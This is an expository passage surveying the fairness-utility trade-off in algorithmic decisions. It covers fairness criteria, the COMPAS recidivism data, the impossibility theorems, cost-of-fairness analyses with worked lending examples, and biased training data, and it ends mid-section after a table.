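# The Fairness-Utility Trade-off in Algorithmic Decision Making

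## What is being traded: fairness criteria and kinds of utility

Lenders, courts, employers and public agencies use statistical predictions to make decisions about people. A bank estimates how likely an applicant is to repay before it grants a loan, and a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial may consult an estimate of how likely that defendant is to commit another crime. Researchers in computer science, economics and philosophy have proposed mathematical criteria for when such decisions are fair to different groups, usually races or sexes. The fairness-utility trade-off is the loss of utility that meeting one of these criteria supposedly causes for the bank, the court or somebody else. For example, a bank that must approve two groups of applicants at equal rates may earn less than a bank that lends as it likes. Whether there is a loss, how large it is and who bears it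 depend on which fairness criterion is used and whose utility is counted.

### From a score to a decision

The *decision-maker* is the person or organization that decides, and the *decision subjects* are the people it decides about. The decision-maker must act before it knows the outcome that matters, such as whether a borrower will repay. It uses a model that turns facts about each person, such as income or past convictions, into a *risk score*, the estimated probability that the outcome will occur. A *threshold rule* then turns the score into an action. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (Hertweck, Baumann et al., 2022) gives the example of a lender that approves everyone whose estimated probability of repayment is above 80 percent. The model and the threshold are separate choices, so a cautious lender and a generous one can use the same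 model with different thresholds, and a single lender can set different thresholds for different groups.

The most disputed data in the field concern COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. The counts below come from *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by the American investigative newsroom ProPublica. Its reporters obtained 2013 and 2014 scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, compared them with arrests over the next two years, and treated any score of 5 or more as "higher risk."

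| | Rated low risk | Rated higher risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants, no new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black defendants, new arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White defendants, no new arrest | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White defendants, new arrest | 461 | 505 | 966 |

The *base rate*, the share of a group for whom the outcome occurs, is 51 percent among the Black defendants and 39 percent among the white ones. A *false positive* is a person rated higher-risk who is not arrested again. A *false negative* is a person rated low-risk who is arrested again.

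### The criteria

Let D = 1 stand for the decision or label (here, "higher risk"), Y = 1 for the outcome (a new arrest), S for the score, and G for the group, either a or b. P(D = 1 | G = a) is then the share of group a that receives the label.

*Demographic parity*, which some papers call statistical parity, holds when both groups receive the decision at the same rate:

P(D = 1 | G = a) = P(D = 1 | G = b)

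Demographic parity requires a decision rule to select the same percentage of each group. COMPAS fails this criterion because it rated 59 percent of Black defendants and 35 percent of white defendants as higher risk. The criterion takes no account of the actual outcome, Y. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a bank could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each group.

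*Equal opportunity* is their own proposal. It requires equal true positive rates:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = b)

Hardt and his co-authors considered decisions such as loans, where D = 1 means approval and Y = 1 means that the applicant would repay. Under their criterion, applicants who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to.

*Predictive equality* applies the same idea to people for whom the outcome does not occur, and requires equal false positive rates:

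P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = b)

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) applies the criterion of equal false positive rates to detention before trial. Courts meet it if they detain the same share of each race among defendants who would commit no violent crime if released. In the table, the false positive rates are 45 percent for Black defendants and 23 percent for white defendants.

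*Equalized odds* combines the two requirements:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

A value of 1 stands for the favorable decision at a bank but the unfavorable one in the court data. A defendant who merits release has Y = 0, so predictive equality does for that defendant what equal opportunity does for a creditworthy applicant.

All four are *parity criteria* for decisions: each requires some rate to be equal across groups. *Calibration* is a condition on the score. A given score must go with the same frequency of the outcome in both groups:

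P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b), for every score s

Without calibration, a judge has a reason to read a score of 7 differently for Black and white defendants. Predictive parity, a related criterion, compares the groups' rates of new arrest among everyone above the threshold. COMPAS comes close to satisfying it, since 63 percent of the Black defendants and 59 percent of the white defendants with a higher-risk rating had a new arrest.

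### The COMPAS dispute and the impossibility results

In May 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Its main complaint was about false positives. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been rated higher-risk. White defendants who did reoffend were more likely than Black ones to have been rated low-risk (48 percent against 28 percent). Northpointe replied that defendants with a higher-risk rating were nearly equally likely to reoffend whether they were Black or white, and other researchers confirmed that the scores were calibrated.

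*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that an error in processing the data had inflated the two-year recidivism rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. Correcting the error changes the predictive values, on which Northpointe relied, but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so the original complaint still stands.

Each side was right about its own criterion, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why no adjustment of the tool could satisfy both. Let p be a group's base rate, PPV the share of people above the threshold for whom the outcome occurs, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. Then, in any group and at any threshold,

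FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 60 percent and a false negative rate of 40 percent for both Black and white defendants. With the Broward County base rates of 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, the false positive rates are 42 percent and 26 percent. Equalizing them requires letting either PPV or the false negative rate differ by race, and the change can be large. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the Black false positive rate to the white one, with PPV held at the white level, would mean rating about 70 percent of the Black defendants who reoffend as low-risk, compared with 28 percent in the data.

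A second theorem, from Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, applies to the scores before anyone sets a threshold. It involves three conditions:

1. The scores are calibrated in a strict sense: in each group, a score of 0.7 goes with the outcome in 70 percent of cases.
2. People for whom the outcome occurs have the same average score in both groups.
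3. People for whom it does not occur also have the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Strict calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. If x is the average score among people with the outcome and y is the average among people without it, then p = px + (1 − p)y, and so p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y. Two groups with different values of p can share the same x and y only when x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and his co-authors also prove that scores can nearly meet the three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. These results hold whether a model or a human assigns the scores.

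These theorems establish that a decision-maker who meets one fairness criterion will usually violate another. Neither contains a utility function, so they don't show that fairness loses money or reduces safety. Where base rates are equal, a court could meet all three of the conditions above by giving every defendant the same score, though the scores would be useless to a judge. Perfect scores, the most useful possible, would also meet them. Demographic parity is the exception among the criteria here. Hardt and colleagues point out that even a perfect predictor violates it when base rates differ. A decision-maker that must satisfy it then has to make some decisions it knows are wrong by its own standards.

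### Whose utility

Utility is how much a decision is worth to a particular person or institution. A lender's utility is roughly its profit. Hertweck and colleagues define a decision subject's utility as the benefit or harm that the person derives from receiving a certain decision. The same loan can be worth a great deal to a borrower who can repay it and very little to one who can't. Decision subjects' welfare, meaning how well off the decisions leave them, is therefore different from the rate at which they receive loans.

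In pretrial detention the court acts for the public. Corbett-Davies and colleagues write the utility of a detention rule as E[YD] − cE[D], where D = 1 means the court detains the defendant and E is the average over all defendants. The first term represents the violent crimes that detention prevents, and the second represents the social and economic costs of detention, with c the cost of detaining one person in units of crime prevented. They call this *immediate* utility because it omits long-term effects. A defendant's own interest enters only through c, which is the same for every defendant. ProPublica made a related point in its response to Northpointe, that the tool's customers are mainly judges and that things look very different to a defendant whom it wrongly marks as a future criminal.

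Online advertising involves more parties. Advertisers pay to reach people, the platform sells them space and predicts who will respond, and users see only some of the advertisements. Kleinberg and colleagues mention the possibility that women, as a group, see advertisements for lower-paying jobs. A rule against that could help some users, hurt some advertisers and leave the platform unaffected, or it could distribute the gains and losses differently.

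Many studies measure none of these utilities. They report accuracy, the share of correct predictions, as a stand-in for the decision-maker's utility. According to *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026), the two coincide when both kinds of correct decision have equal utility and so do both kinds of error. This condition does not hold in lending. Suppose a lender gains 10 on a loan that is repaid, loses 40 on a default and gets nothing from a refusal. It does best by approving only applicants whose chance of repaying is above 40 / (10 + 40), or 80 percent. The most accurate rule would approve everyone above 50 percent, including applicants with a 60 percent chance of repaying, on whom the lender loses an average of 10 each.

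In criminal justice, the asymmetry is reversed. Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as costly as a false positive. If correct decisions are assigned zero cost, a ratio of 2.6 implies detaining everyone whose risk is above 28 percent, and a ratio of 15 implies a threshold of about 6 percent. It is therefore hard to tell how much anyone loses when a study reports only that a fairness requirement lowers accuracy by one percentage point.

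### The cost of fairness and the Pareto frontier

The *cost of fairness* to a given party is the utility that this party loses when a decision-maker adds a fairness requirement:

cost = U(best rule without the requirement) − U(best rule that meets it)

When a decision rule is chosen to maximize one party's utility, adding a fairness requirement cannot make that party better off, because every rule that meets the requirement was already available. The requirement can make other parties better or worse off.

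Corbett-Davies and colleagues showed that, without a fairness requirement, the best rule is to detain every defendant whose risk is at least c, whatever their race. Under demographic parity or predictive equality, the best rule generally has a separate threshold for each group. The court might then release a Black defendant with a risk of 15 percent and detain a white defendant with the same risk. Moving either threshold away from c means releasing people whose detention would be a net benefit, or detaining people whose detention would not. They found that the resulting loss of utility could be large in Broward County.

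Fairness also comes in degrees, so one can ask how much utility is lost with each increase in fairness. Every available rule yields some utility for the decision-maker and some degree of fairness. A rule is *Pareto-dominated* if another rule is at least as good in both fairness and utility and better in at least one. The remaining rules form the *Pareto frontier*, along which any gain in fairness reduces utility. A decision-maker whose current rule is dominated can improve fairness or utility without reducing the other.

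The shape of the frontier depends heavily on definitions. Using a dataset of German loan applicants, Gupta and colleagues found that a lender with group-specific rules could keep about 98 percent of its maximum utility if fairness meant making the worse-off group as well off as possible. The lender kept less than 75 percent if fairness meant removing every difference in utility between the groups.

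The information available for prediction matters too. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, draw the frontier in terms of two groups' error rates, and count a rule as fairer when the gap between those rates is smaller. If a hospital's records are more precise for rich patients than for poor ones, even the algorithm that is best for poor patients may make fewer mistakes about rich ones. When that happens, errors rise for both groups along part of the frontier while the gap narrows. This is a severe form of *leveling down*, which means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off while the other group gains nothing. Liang, Lu and Mu prove that if each group instead has the lower error rate under the algorithm that is best for it, no concern for this kind of fairness can justify a change that raises both error rates.

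### What an inherent trade-off requires

The argument that a constraint can only reduce utility is mathematically sound, but applying it to real decisions requires premises that often go unstated. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (De-Arteaga, Feuerriegel and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) lists four.

1. *The utility function is strictly convex.* The phrase comes from minimization problems, and its point here is that exactly one solution is best. Where several models tie, a decision-maker can pick the fairest at no loss, though it is unlikely to find that model unless it looks for it.
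2. *There is no sampling bias.* If the training data underrepresent a group, the model that looks best in training may make costly errors about that group in use.
3. *The objective measures what matters, without error.* A bank that underestimates how likely women are to repay harms those women and forgoes profit. In the COMPAS data, arrest is a *proxy label*, a recorded outcome that takes the place of the one of interest. Chouldechova notes that American police cleared only 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes, so some of the people without a new arrest probably did reoffend.
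4. *There is no feedback from decisions to later utility.* People who expect unfair refusals may invest less in their own qualifications, and a firm's reputation can suffer.

When one of these premises fails, the trade-off may disappear, but it can also persist. A lender may have no better data, and even accurate data can record an injustice. De-Arteaga and colleagues discuss Amazon's choice of areas for free same-day delivery, which favored zip codes with many Prime subscribers and left out predominantly Black neighborhoods. People objected even though Amazon may have counted its customers correctly, and better measurement would not have resolved their objections.

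Researchers have taken five positions on these premises. Some hold that the loss of utility is inherent, since a decision-maker who already pursues its goal as well as the data allow can only do worse under a further constraint. Others reply that much of the measured loss comes from biased data, because scoring decisions against distorted records counts some corrections as errors. Work on *model multiplicity*, the existence of many almost equally accurate models that decide differently about individuals, supports a third view, that the loss is small in practice. Advocates of a welfare standard think that parity is the wrong measure and would instead measure how well off decision subjects are under each rule. Defenders of parity grant that it may reduce utility even when all four premises hold, but argue that it is worth the loss.

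## The case that fairness constraints cost the decision-maker

Corbett-Davies and colleagues argued that fairness constraints inherently leave the decision-maker worse off. They proved a theorem about a court's best rule for pretrial detention, with and without a fairness requirement, and then estimated how much such a requirement would reduce public safety in one Florida county.

### The best rule without a fairness requirement

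Let X stand for everything the court can observe about a defendant, and let d(X) be the probability that it detains a person with those features. The immediate utility of the rule d is

u(d, c) = E[Y d(X)] − c E[d(X)]

Here Y = 1 for a defendant who would commit a violent crime if released, and c, a number between 0 and 1, is the cost of one detention. The court knows only the risk score p(X) when it decides, so it can rewrite the formula as

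u(d, c) = E[d(X)(p(X) − c)]

Detaining a defendant with risk p(X) adds p(X) − c to expected utility. If c is 0.2, detaining someone with a 35 percent risk adds 0.15, and detaining someone with a 5 percent risk subtracts 0.15. The best unconstrained rule is therefore to detain defendants above a single risk threshold, c, whatever their race.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues see a uniform threshold as itself a kind of fairness, because the court holds everyone to the same standard. They add that race-specific thresholds would probably trigger strict scrutiny, the most demanding test American courts apply under the Equal Protection Clause.

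They also concede that a uniform threshold can hide discrimination in how the scores are made. Suppose that 20 percent of each race would reoffend and that the court detains anyone with a score above 30 percent. An official uses prior arrests to give Black defendants scores of 10, 20 or 40 percent, but gives every white defendant the average score of 20 percent. Both sets of scores are calibrated, yet the court detains some Black defendants and no white ones.

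### Why parity calls for different thresholds

Demographic parity requires the court to detain the same share of each group. For any given share, the court prevents the most crime by detaining the riskiest people in each group. If risk scores run higher in one group, the least risky person it detains there will have a higher score than the least risky person it detains in the other, so the thresholds differ.

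The court still has to choose the share. Raising it slightly adds a few people from each group, which is worthwhile as long as their average risk is above c. At the best share, the average of the two thresholds, weighted by group size, therefore equals c. If c is 0.2 and the groups are the same size, the thresholds might be 0.25 and 0.15.

Predictive equality is harder to analyze because it concerns only the harmless defendants, those who would commit no violent crime if released. The proof works by swapping people within a group. Suppose the court detains ten people with a risk of 10 percent and releases others with a risk of 40 percent. On average, nine of the ten are harmless. If the court instead releases the ten and detains 15 of the riskier people, nine of those are also harmless on average. The false positive rate stays the same, but the court prevents six violent crimes instead of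 one. The five extra detentions reduce utility by 5c, which is less than the gain of 5 from preventing five more crimes, because c is below 1. A swap like this improves any rule that detains people while releasing riskier members of the same group, so the best rule is a threshold within each group. A common threshold usually produces a higher false positive rate in the group with more high-risk members, so the court again needs two thresholds.

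Liu and colleagues (2018) extended the theorem in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, proving that thresholds are also best for a lender under demographic parity. The same holds under equal opportunity if the expected profit on an applicant, divided by the chance of repayment, rises with the score.

Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, cover partial fairness as well as full parity, and allow for decisions that benefit some people and harm others. They measure fairness by a single number that depends on how well each group fares on average. Every rule on their Pareto frontier sets a separate threshold for each group. Better information could make it possible to beat that frontier, but with the same information no algorithm can, whether the designer alters the training data, the training process or the finished scores.

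An algorithm can apply different thresholds to different groups even when group membership is hidden from it. Wilms and Heitz examined a method for balancing accuracy against equal selection rates, using it to predict which American adults earn more than $50,000. The algorithm had no access to group membership. Yet in a solution with more equal selection rates, they found a lower threshold for one group and a higher threshold for the other, both only slightly blurred. This can happen when other features reveal group membership well enough. Wilms and Heitz ask whether a court that treats explicit group thresholds as discriminatory should treat such an algorithm the same way.

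### A lender with two groups of applicants

Suppose a lender gains 1 when a borrower repays and loses 4 when a borrower defaults. It expects to earn p − 4(1 − p), or 5p − 4, from an applicant who repays with probability p, so it breaks even when p is 0.8. It expects to gain 0.5 from an applicant at 0.9 and lose 0.5 on an applicant at 0.7. Two groups have 100 applicants each. Group A has 50 at 0.9 and 50 at 0.7, while group B has 20 at 0.9 and 80 at 0.7.

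| Requirement | Approved in A | Approved in B | Lender's profit | Cost to the lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 20 | 35 | 0 |
| Demographic parity | 20 to 50 | same number as in A | 20 | 15 |
| Equal opportunity | about 22 | 20 | about 20.8 | about 14.2 |
| Equal false positive rates | 50 | 35 | 27.5 | 7.5 |

Under demographic parity, the lender approves equal numbers from the two groups. The first 20 applicants in each group are all at 0.9, and these 40 loans earn the lender 20. Each further pair adds one applicant from group A at 0.9 and one from group B at 0.7, and the gain on the first cancels the loss on the second. The lender therefore earns 20 whether it approves 20, 35 or 50 people in each group.

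Demographic parity allows the lender to approve either 20 or 50 applicants in each group. The lender has no financial reason to prefer either option, but the choice matters to applicants. If it approves 20 in each group, 30 creditworthy applicants in group A lose their loans and nobody in group B gains one, which is called leveling down. If it approves 50 in each, nobody in group A loses a loan and 30 more people in group B get one, of whom about 21 will repay and nine will default. Whether a loan helps someone who is likely to default is a separate question about later effects on borrowers.

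Equal opportunity gives the lender a reason to lower group A's approval rate instead of raising group B's. In group A, 80 of the 100 applicants would repay a loan, and in group B 74 would. Without the equal opportunity requirement, the lender approves 56 percent of the future repayers in group A and 24 percent of those in group B. Raising group B's rate to 56 percent would reduce its profit to 18.1, while lowering group A's rate to 24 percent would leave a profit of 20.8. A lender that cares only about profit will therefore refuse 28 people in group A whom it would otherwise approve, and approve nobody new in group B.

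Under equal false positive rates, people who would default have the same chance of a loan in both groups. Few people would choose this standard for lending, but it costs the lender the least of the three. The lender complies by making 15 more loans in group B.

### The estimate for Broward County

To estimate how much a decision-maker might lose to fairness constraints in practice, Corbett-Davies and colleagues used ProPublica's data on 3,377 Black and white defendants. Because COMPAS scores are coarse and the tool's makers had not fitted it to Broward County, they trained their own model to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years, using every available feature except race. Their model gave a randomly chosen reoffender a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender 75 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for COMPAS. Adding race to the model did not improve this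 result.

Every rule in the comparison detains 30 percent of defendants, the share with a COMPAS score of 5 or more, so any increase in crime comes from detaining different people rather than fewer people. Besides demographic parity and predictive equality, the researchers tested *conditional statistical parity*, which requires equal detention rates among defendants who are alike on factors that the court considers legitimate. The only factor they counted as legitimate was the number of prior convictions, which they grouped into four bands. If they had counted every feature as legitimate, the criterion would have imposed no constraint.

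| Requirement | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees who are low-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 9% | 17% |
| Predictive equality | 7% | 14% |
| Conditional statistical parity | 4% | 10% |

Out of every 1,000 defendants, a court that follows demographic parity detains about 51 whom it would release if it considered only public safety, and releases the same number of riskier defendants in their place.

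The rule that prevents the most crime also places a heavier burden on Black defendants, detaining 40 percent of them and 18 percent of white defendants. Among people who were not arrested for a violent crime in the two years, it detains 32 percent of Black defendants and 14 percent of white defendants.

These estimates come from one county and one detention rate, and the data have a known flaw. Barenstein found that ProPublica's two-year file on violent crime includes too many reoffenders because of the same processing error as in its general file. Corbett-Davies and colleagues selected their sample the same way. The error probably distorts the percentage increases less than it distorts the crime rate itself, because it affects both the unconstrained and constrained rules.

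### Why the cost varies

Fairness constraints reduce the decision-maker's utility because groups have different distributions of risk, and they can do so even when the groups' base rates are equal. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated two groups with the same average risk, one of which had more people at very low and very high risk. A single threshold produced higher detention and false positive rates in that group.

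The same thing can happen to the lender. Group A has a base rate of 80 percent, and so would a group C with 80 applicants at 0.85 and 20 at 0.6. The lender would approve 50 people in group A and 80 in group C, and demographic parity would cost it 7.5. Equal base rates are enough to avoid the impossibility theorems about COMPAS, but the lender can still lose from parity.

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, proved that the loss from a fairness constraint depends on how closely the probability of the outcome is aligned with the probability of belonging to a particular group. When the features that predict repayment also predict race, a lender that must approve each racial group at the same rate must disregard much of what it knows about repayment.

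In *Resource-constrained Fairness*, Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) tested several such influences by altering a single income dataset. They measured the decision-maker's loss as the drop in *precision*, the share of selected people who merit selection. Narrowing the gap in base rates reduced this loss, as did shrinking the disadvantaged group, because the decision-maker then had fewer decisions to change.

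When the researchers added random noise to everyone's features, fairness constraints reduced the decision-maker's utility less, since swapping one candidate for another loses little when the model can barely tell them apart. Adding noise only to the disadvantaged group's features increased the loss, especially under equal opportunity. If a decision-maker cannot identify the qualified members of one group, it can equalize true positive rates only by making worse decisions about the other group or by selecting many unqualified people from the first.

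The decision-maker's loss also depends on how strict the constraint is. The first steps toward parity usually lose little utility, because they change decisions about people close to the threshold, where either decision has almost the same value. A court that detains people above a 20 percent risk loses very little by releasing someone at 21 percent. Each further step loses more because it reaches people farther from the threshold. If people are spread fairly evenly around the threshold, closing half of a gap loses about a quarter as much utility as closing all of it.

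How a requirement is loosened can also change who benefits. Hardt and colleagues discuss the "80% rule" in the legal literature, under which a group's approval rate must be at least 80 percent of the other group's. The lender in the example would approve 50 people in group A and 40 in group B, for a profit of 25. Under full parity, it was indifferent between refusing more people in group A and approving more in group B, but it now prefers to approve more because each loan in group A requires only 0.8 of a loan in group B.

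*Testing Fairness with Utility Trade-offs* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for auditors who accept some inequality. The auditor chooses the largest acceptable gap between groups and the lowest acceptable average utility, then tests whether the data are consistent with both. The test averages this gap over all possible thresholds, because two groups can have equal approval rates at one threshold and very different rates at another.

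### Limited resources

Many decision-makers cannot choose how many people to select. A university has a fixed number of places, and a clinic has a fixed number of appointments. Goethals and colleagues argue that earlier studies of the fairness-utility trade-off confused the effect of selecting different people with the effect of selecting a different number of people. They held the number fixed and measured only the first effect.

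In the lending example, the cost of demographic parity depends on how many loans the lender can make. If it has money for 40 loans, it can make 20 in each group, all to applicants at 0.9, and parity costs it nothing. With 50 loans parity costs 5, and with 70 loans, the number the lender would choose freely, the cost peaks at 15. If it had to make 100 loans, the cost would be zero again, because it would approve all 70 good risks with or without parity.

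Goethals and colleagues found a similar pattern more generally. A fair rule that selects the same number of people as the best rule can differ from it only by swaps, in which one person gains a place and another loses one. The number of swaps cannot exceed the number of people selected or the number rejected. When a decision-maker selects almost nobody or almost everybody, few decisions can change, so the total loss is small. The loss tends to be highest near the selection rate that the decision-maker would choose without a limit, which is where most earlier studies measured it.

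In four of the six datasets that Goethals and colleagues examined, precision fell most when the decision-maker selected few people, because a few bad swaps make up a large share of a short list. Averaged over all selection rates, demographic parity lowered precision by from 0.1 percentage points (images of skin conditions) to 6.9 points (photographs of celebrities). Equal opportunity lowered it by an average of at most 1.4 points in any dataset.

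When the number of places is fixed, leveling down also means something different, namely leaving places empty for the sake of equality. If the lender must make 70 loans, it cannot comply with demographic parity by cutting group A's loans to 20. It has to approve 35 people in each group, so group B gains the 15 loans that group A loses. Goethals and colleagues prove that when selection is a benefit and places are limited, making the worst-off group as well off as possible leads to equality between the groups.

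Small average losses do not guarantee a small loss in the next case. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) proves that under strict capacity limits, the utility lost to a fairness requirement can be unbounded. It also proposes a variant of equal opportunity and an adaptation of proportional fairness, a standard from resource allocation theory, and shows that the loss under each is bounded.

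### The odd rules that predictive parity can require

Predictive parity requires the people selected from each group to have the same rate of the outcome. This costs the lender in the example nothing, because everyone the lender approves has a 90 percent chance of repaying. In other cases, predictive parity leads to strange decisions.

In *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022) simulated a bank that gains 7 on a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default, so it would normally lend to anyone with a repayment probability above 30 percent. The average repayment probability is 39 percent in a large group of 20,000 applicants and 60 percent in a small group of 2,000. When the bank uses the same threshold for both groups, 51 percent of borrowers in the large group repay, compared with 63 percent in the small group. Predictive parity requires these two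 repayment rates to be equal. The most profitable shared rate is 56 percent, because large changes in lending cost the bank less in the small group.

But 60 percent of the small group's applicants would repay, so approving all of them would put the repayment rate above the required 56 percent. To lower it, the bank refuses the applicants most likely to repay, those with more than an 84 percent chance, and lends to all the others, including those almost certain to default. Baumann and colleagues call this an extreme form of within-group unfairness.

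When the two groups are equally large, this reversal disappears, but the disadvantaged group faces a stricter standard. The bank sets a threshold of 44 percent for that group, which has the lower repayment rate, and 8 percent for the other. Baumann and colleagues found a similar problem in the COMPAS data when they weighted a missed reoffender ten times as heavily as a needless detention. To achieve predictive parity, the court would detain white defendants with a risk above 27 percent and nonwhite defendants with a risk above 5 percent.

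Favier and Calders (2024), in *Cherry on the Cake*, show that maximizing performance and a fairness measure together often forces a model, even one designed in good faith, into some degree of cherry-picking, the deliberate selection of weak candidates from a group. Researchers have usually associated the practice with bad faith, as when a firm wants to satisfy a fairness test while changing as little as possible. Wilms and Heitz also found cherry-picking when fairness means equal average benefit and the decision can do harm, as with a treatment that saves the sick but has severe side effects for the healthy. In their simulation, most of the Pareto frontier consisted of rules that selected the least suitable members of one group.

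A stronger requirement, *sufficiency*, adds that the people *rejected* from each group must also have the outcome at the same rate. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) reports a test on FICO scores, which American lenders use to judge creditworthiness. The most accurate rule classified 88.2 percent of Black and white borrowers correctly, compared with 86.8 percent for the best rule that met sufficiency. The latter rule could not use a simple threshold for white borrowers. This seemingly modest drop in accuracy does not include the unfairness within groups. Baumann and colleagues prove that the best rule under sufficiency rejects stronger candidates while accepting weaker ones in every group but one.

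### When the cost is zero

Corbett-Davies and colleagues assume that risk scores are spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, with no large clump of people at any one score. Under that assumption, the court has only one best rule. A fairness constraint therefore leaves the court's utility unchanged if the single threshold at c already meets the criterion, and lowers it otherwise. The threshold can meet the criterion if the groups' score distributions are identical, or if they differ but happen to give equal rates at c. The researchers consider an exact match unlikely in practice.

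Better prediction makes equal opportunity and predictive equality easier to satisfy, since a perfect predictor makes no errors that could differ between groups. Hardt and colleagues think this gives decision-makers a useful incentive. A lender bound by equal opportunity bears the cost of its own poor predictions, so it has a reason to collect better data about the groups it understands least.

*Classification with Fairness Constraints* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2018) shows formally that a fairness requirement does not reduce accuracy if two quantities have the same sign for every person. The first is the amount by which the probability of the outcome exceeds one half, and the second is related to the sensitive attribute. If the signs match for nearly everyone, the loss of accuracy is small.

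In practice, many people often share the same score, and then several decision rules may tie for best. For example, a lender with money for 40 loans might have 70 equally good applicants, and some of the possible selections would satisfy parity.

### What immediate utility leaves out

Corbett-Davies and colleagues explicitly acknowledge that immediate utility is a narrow measure that omits long-term effects. They suggest, for example, that lending preferentially to minorities might eventually lead to a more productive distribution of wealth, and so make up for earlier underinvestment in their communities. A rule that reduces a lender's profit at first could therefore be better in the long run.

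The formula also gives every detention the same weight and every violent crime the same weight. Detaining the only caretaker of young children arguably does society more harm than detaining someone without children. The theorem can accommodate such differences, but courts would find them hard to measure. The formula also doesn't suit decisions about the makeup of a whole group. A university may want a class with varied backgrounds, which it cannot get by ranking applicants one at a time.

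A court can also reduce the harm to Black defendants without using separate thresholds for each race. Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention collecting more data to lower error rates, raising the threshold for everyone so that fewer people of any race are wrongly detained, and replacing jail with community supervision so that mistakes do less damage. Some of these measures also cost money or reduce safety, but the theorem does not determine by how much, because it assumes fixed information and options, and these measures change one or the other.

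Finally, the court in Broward County observes arrests, not crimes. If the police patrol minority neighborhoods more heavily, they may arrest Black defendants more often than white defendants who commit the same offenses, and a model trained on those arrests will underestimate the risk that white defendants pose. Corbett-Davies and colleagues think the problem is smaller for violent crime than for minor offenses. They cite Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp, who found that the racial makeup of people arrested for violent offenses is in line with victims' reports and offenders' own accounts.

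## The case that the measured cost comes from biased data

Biased arrest records distort both a court's risk scores and its assessment of its own decisions. If a Black defendant and a white defendant commit the same offense after release but only the Black defendant is arrested, the Black defendant's release counts as a mistake and the white defendant's as a success. A fairness requirement that makes decisions follow arrest records less closely will then seem to reduce public safety, whether or not it does.

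Researchers who make this argument accept that a constraint cannot increase the quantity a decision-maker maximizes, but they object that this is often the wrong quantity. *Proxy utility* is calculated from the recorded outcome, and *true utility* is calculated from the outcome that matters. When the records understate one group's merit, a constraint that lowers proxy utility may raise true utility.

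In the lending example, the lender's profit fell from 35 to 20 when it approved 50 people in each group to satisfy demographic parity. Suppose that 30 of the 80 applicants in group B with a score of 0.7 would repay with probability 0.9, perhaps because the lender has no record of their rent payments. If the lender can still tell that these 30 are the strongest of the 80, it will approve the 50 good risks in each group, and its true profit will rise from 35 to 50. If it can't, it has to choose 30 of the 80 at random. Those loans have a total expected loss of 3.75, which leaves a true profit of 31.25. Parity then costs the lender 3.75, rather than the 15 it would calculate from its records.

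The argument is therefore strongest when the records understate the merit of a whole group but still rank its members in roughly the right order.

### Missing and mislabeled people

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, studied when a fairness constraint can undo the effects of biased training data. Their model has an advantaged group A and a disadvantaged group B, which makes up a share r of the population. A *positive* is a person who merits approval, such as an applicant who would repay a loan. Each group has a rule that is as accurate as the available information allows, and the two rules approve the same share of their groups. Each person's true label differs from the prediction of their group's rule with probability η, which is below one half and is the same for everyone. The two groups therefore have equal base rates, meaning the same share of positives.

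The training data are accurate for group A but biased against group B in one or both of these ways:

- *Under-representation bias:* each positive in group B stays in the data only with probability β. Qualified members of the group might have had other options and never applied, for example.
- *Labeling bias:* each positive in group B receives a negative label with probability ν. For instance, a hiring manager might have given good candidates from the group poor scores.

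In a case with η = 1/3, β = 1/3 and 180 people in each group, the best rule approves 90 people per group. In group B, 60 of those 90 are positives and 30 are negatives, so 67 percent merit approval. The data keep only 20 of the 60 positives but all 30 negatives, which lowers the share to 40 percent. Among the 90 people in group B whom the best rule rejects, the data contain 10 positives and 60 negatives. Negatives therefore outnumber positives among both the approved and the rejected, so an algorithm that minimizes errors on these data will reject everyone in group B.

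| Rule | Errors on the 300 records | Errors on all 360 people |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule for each group | 100 | 120 |
| Best rule for A, reject everyone in B | 90 | 150 |
| Reject everyone | 120 | 180 |

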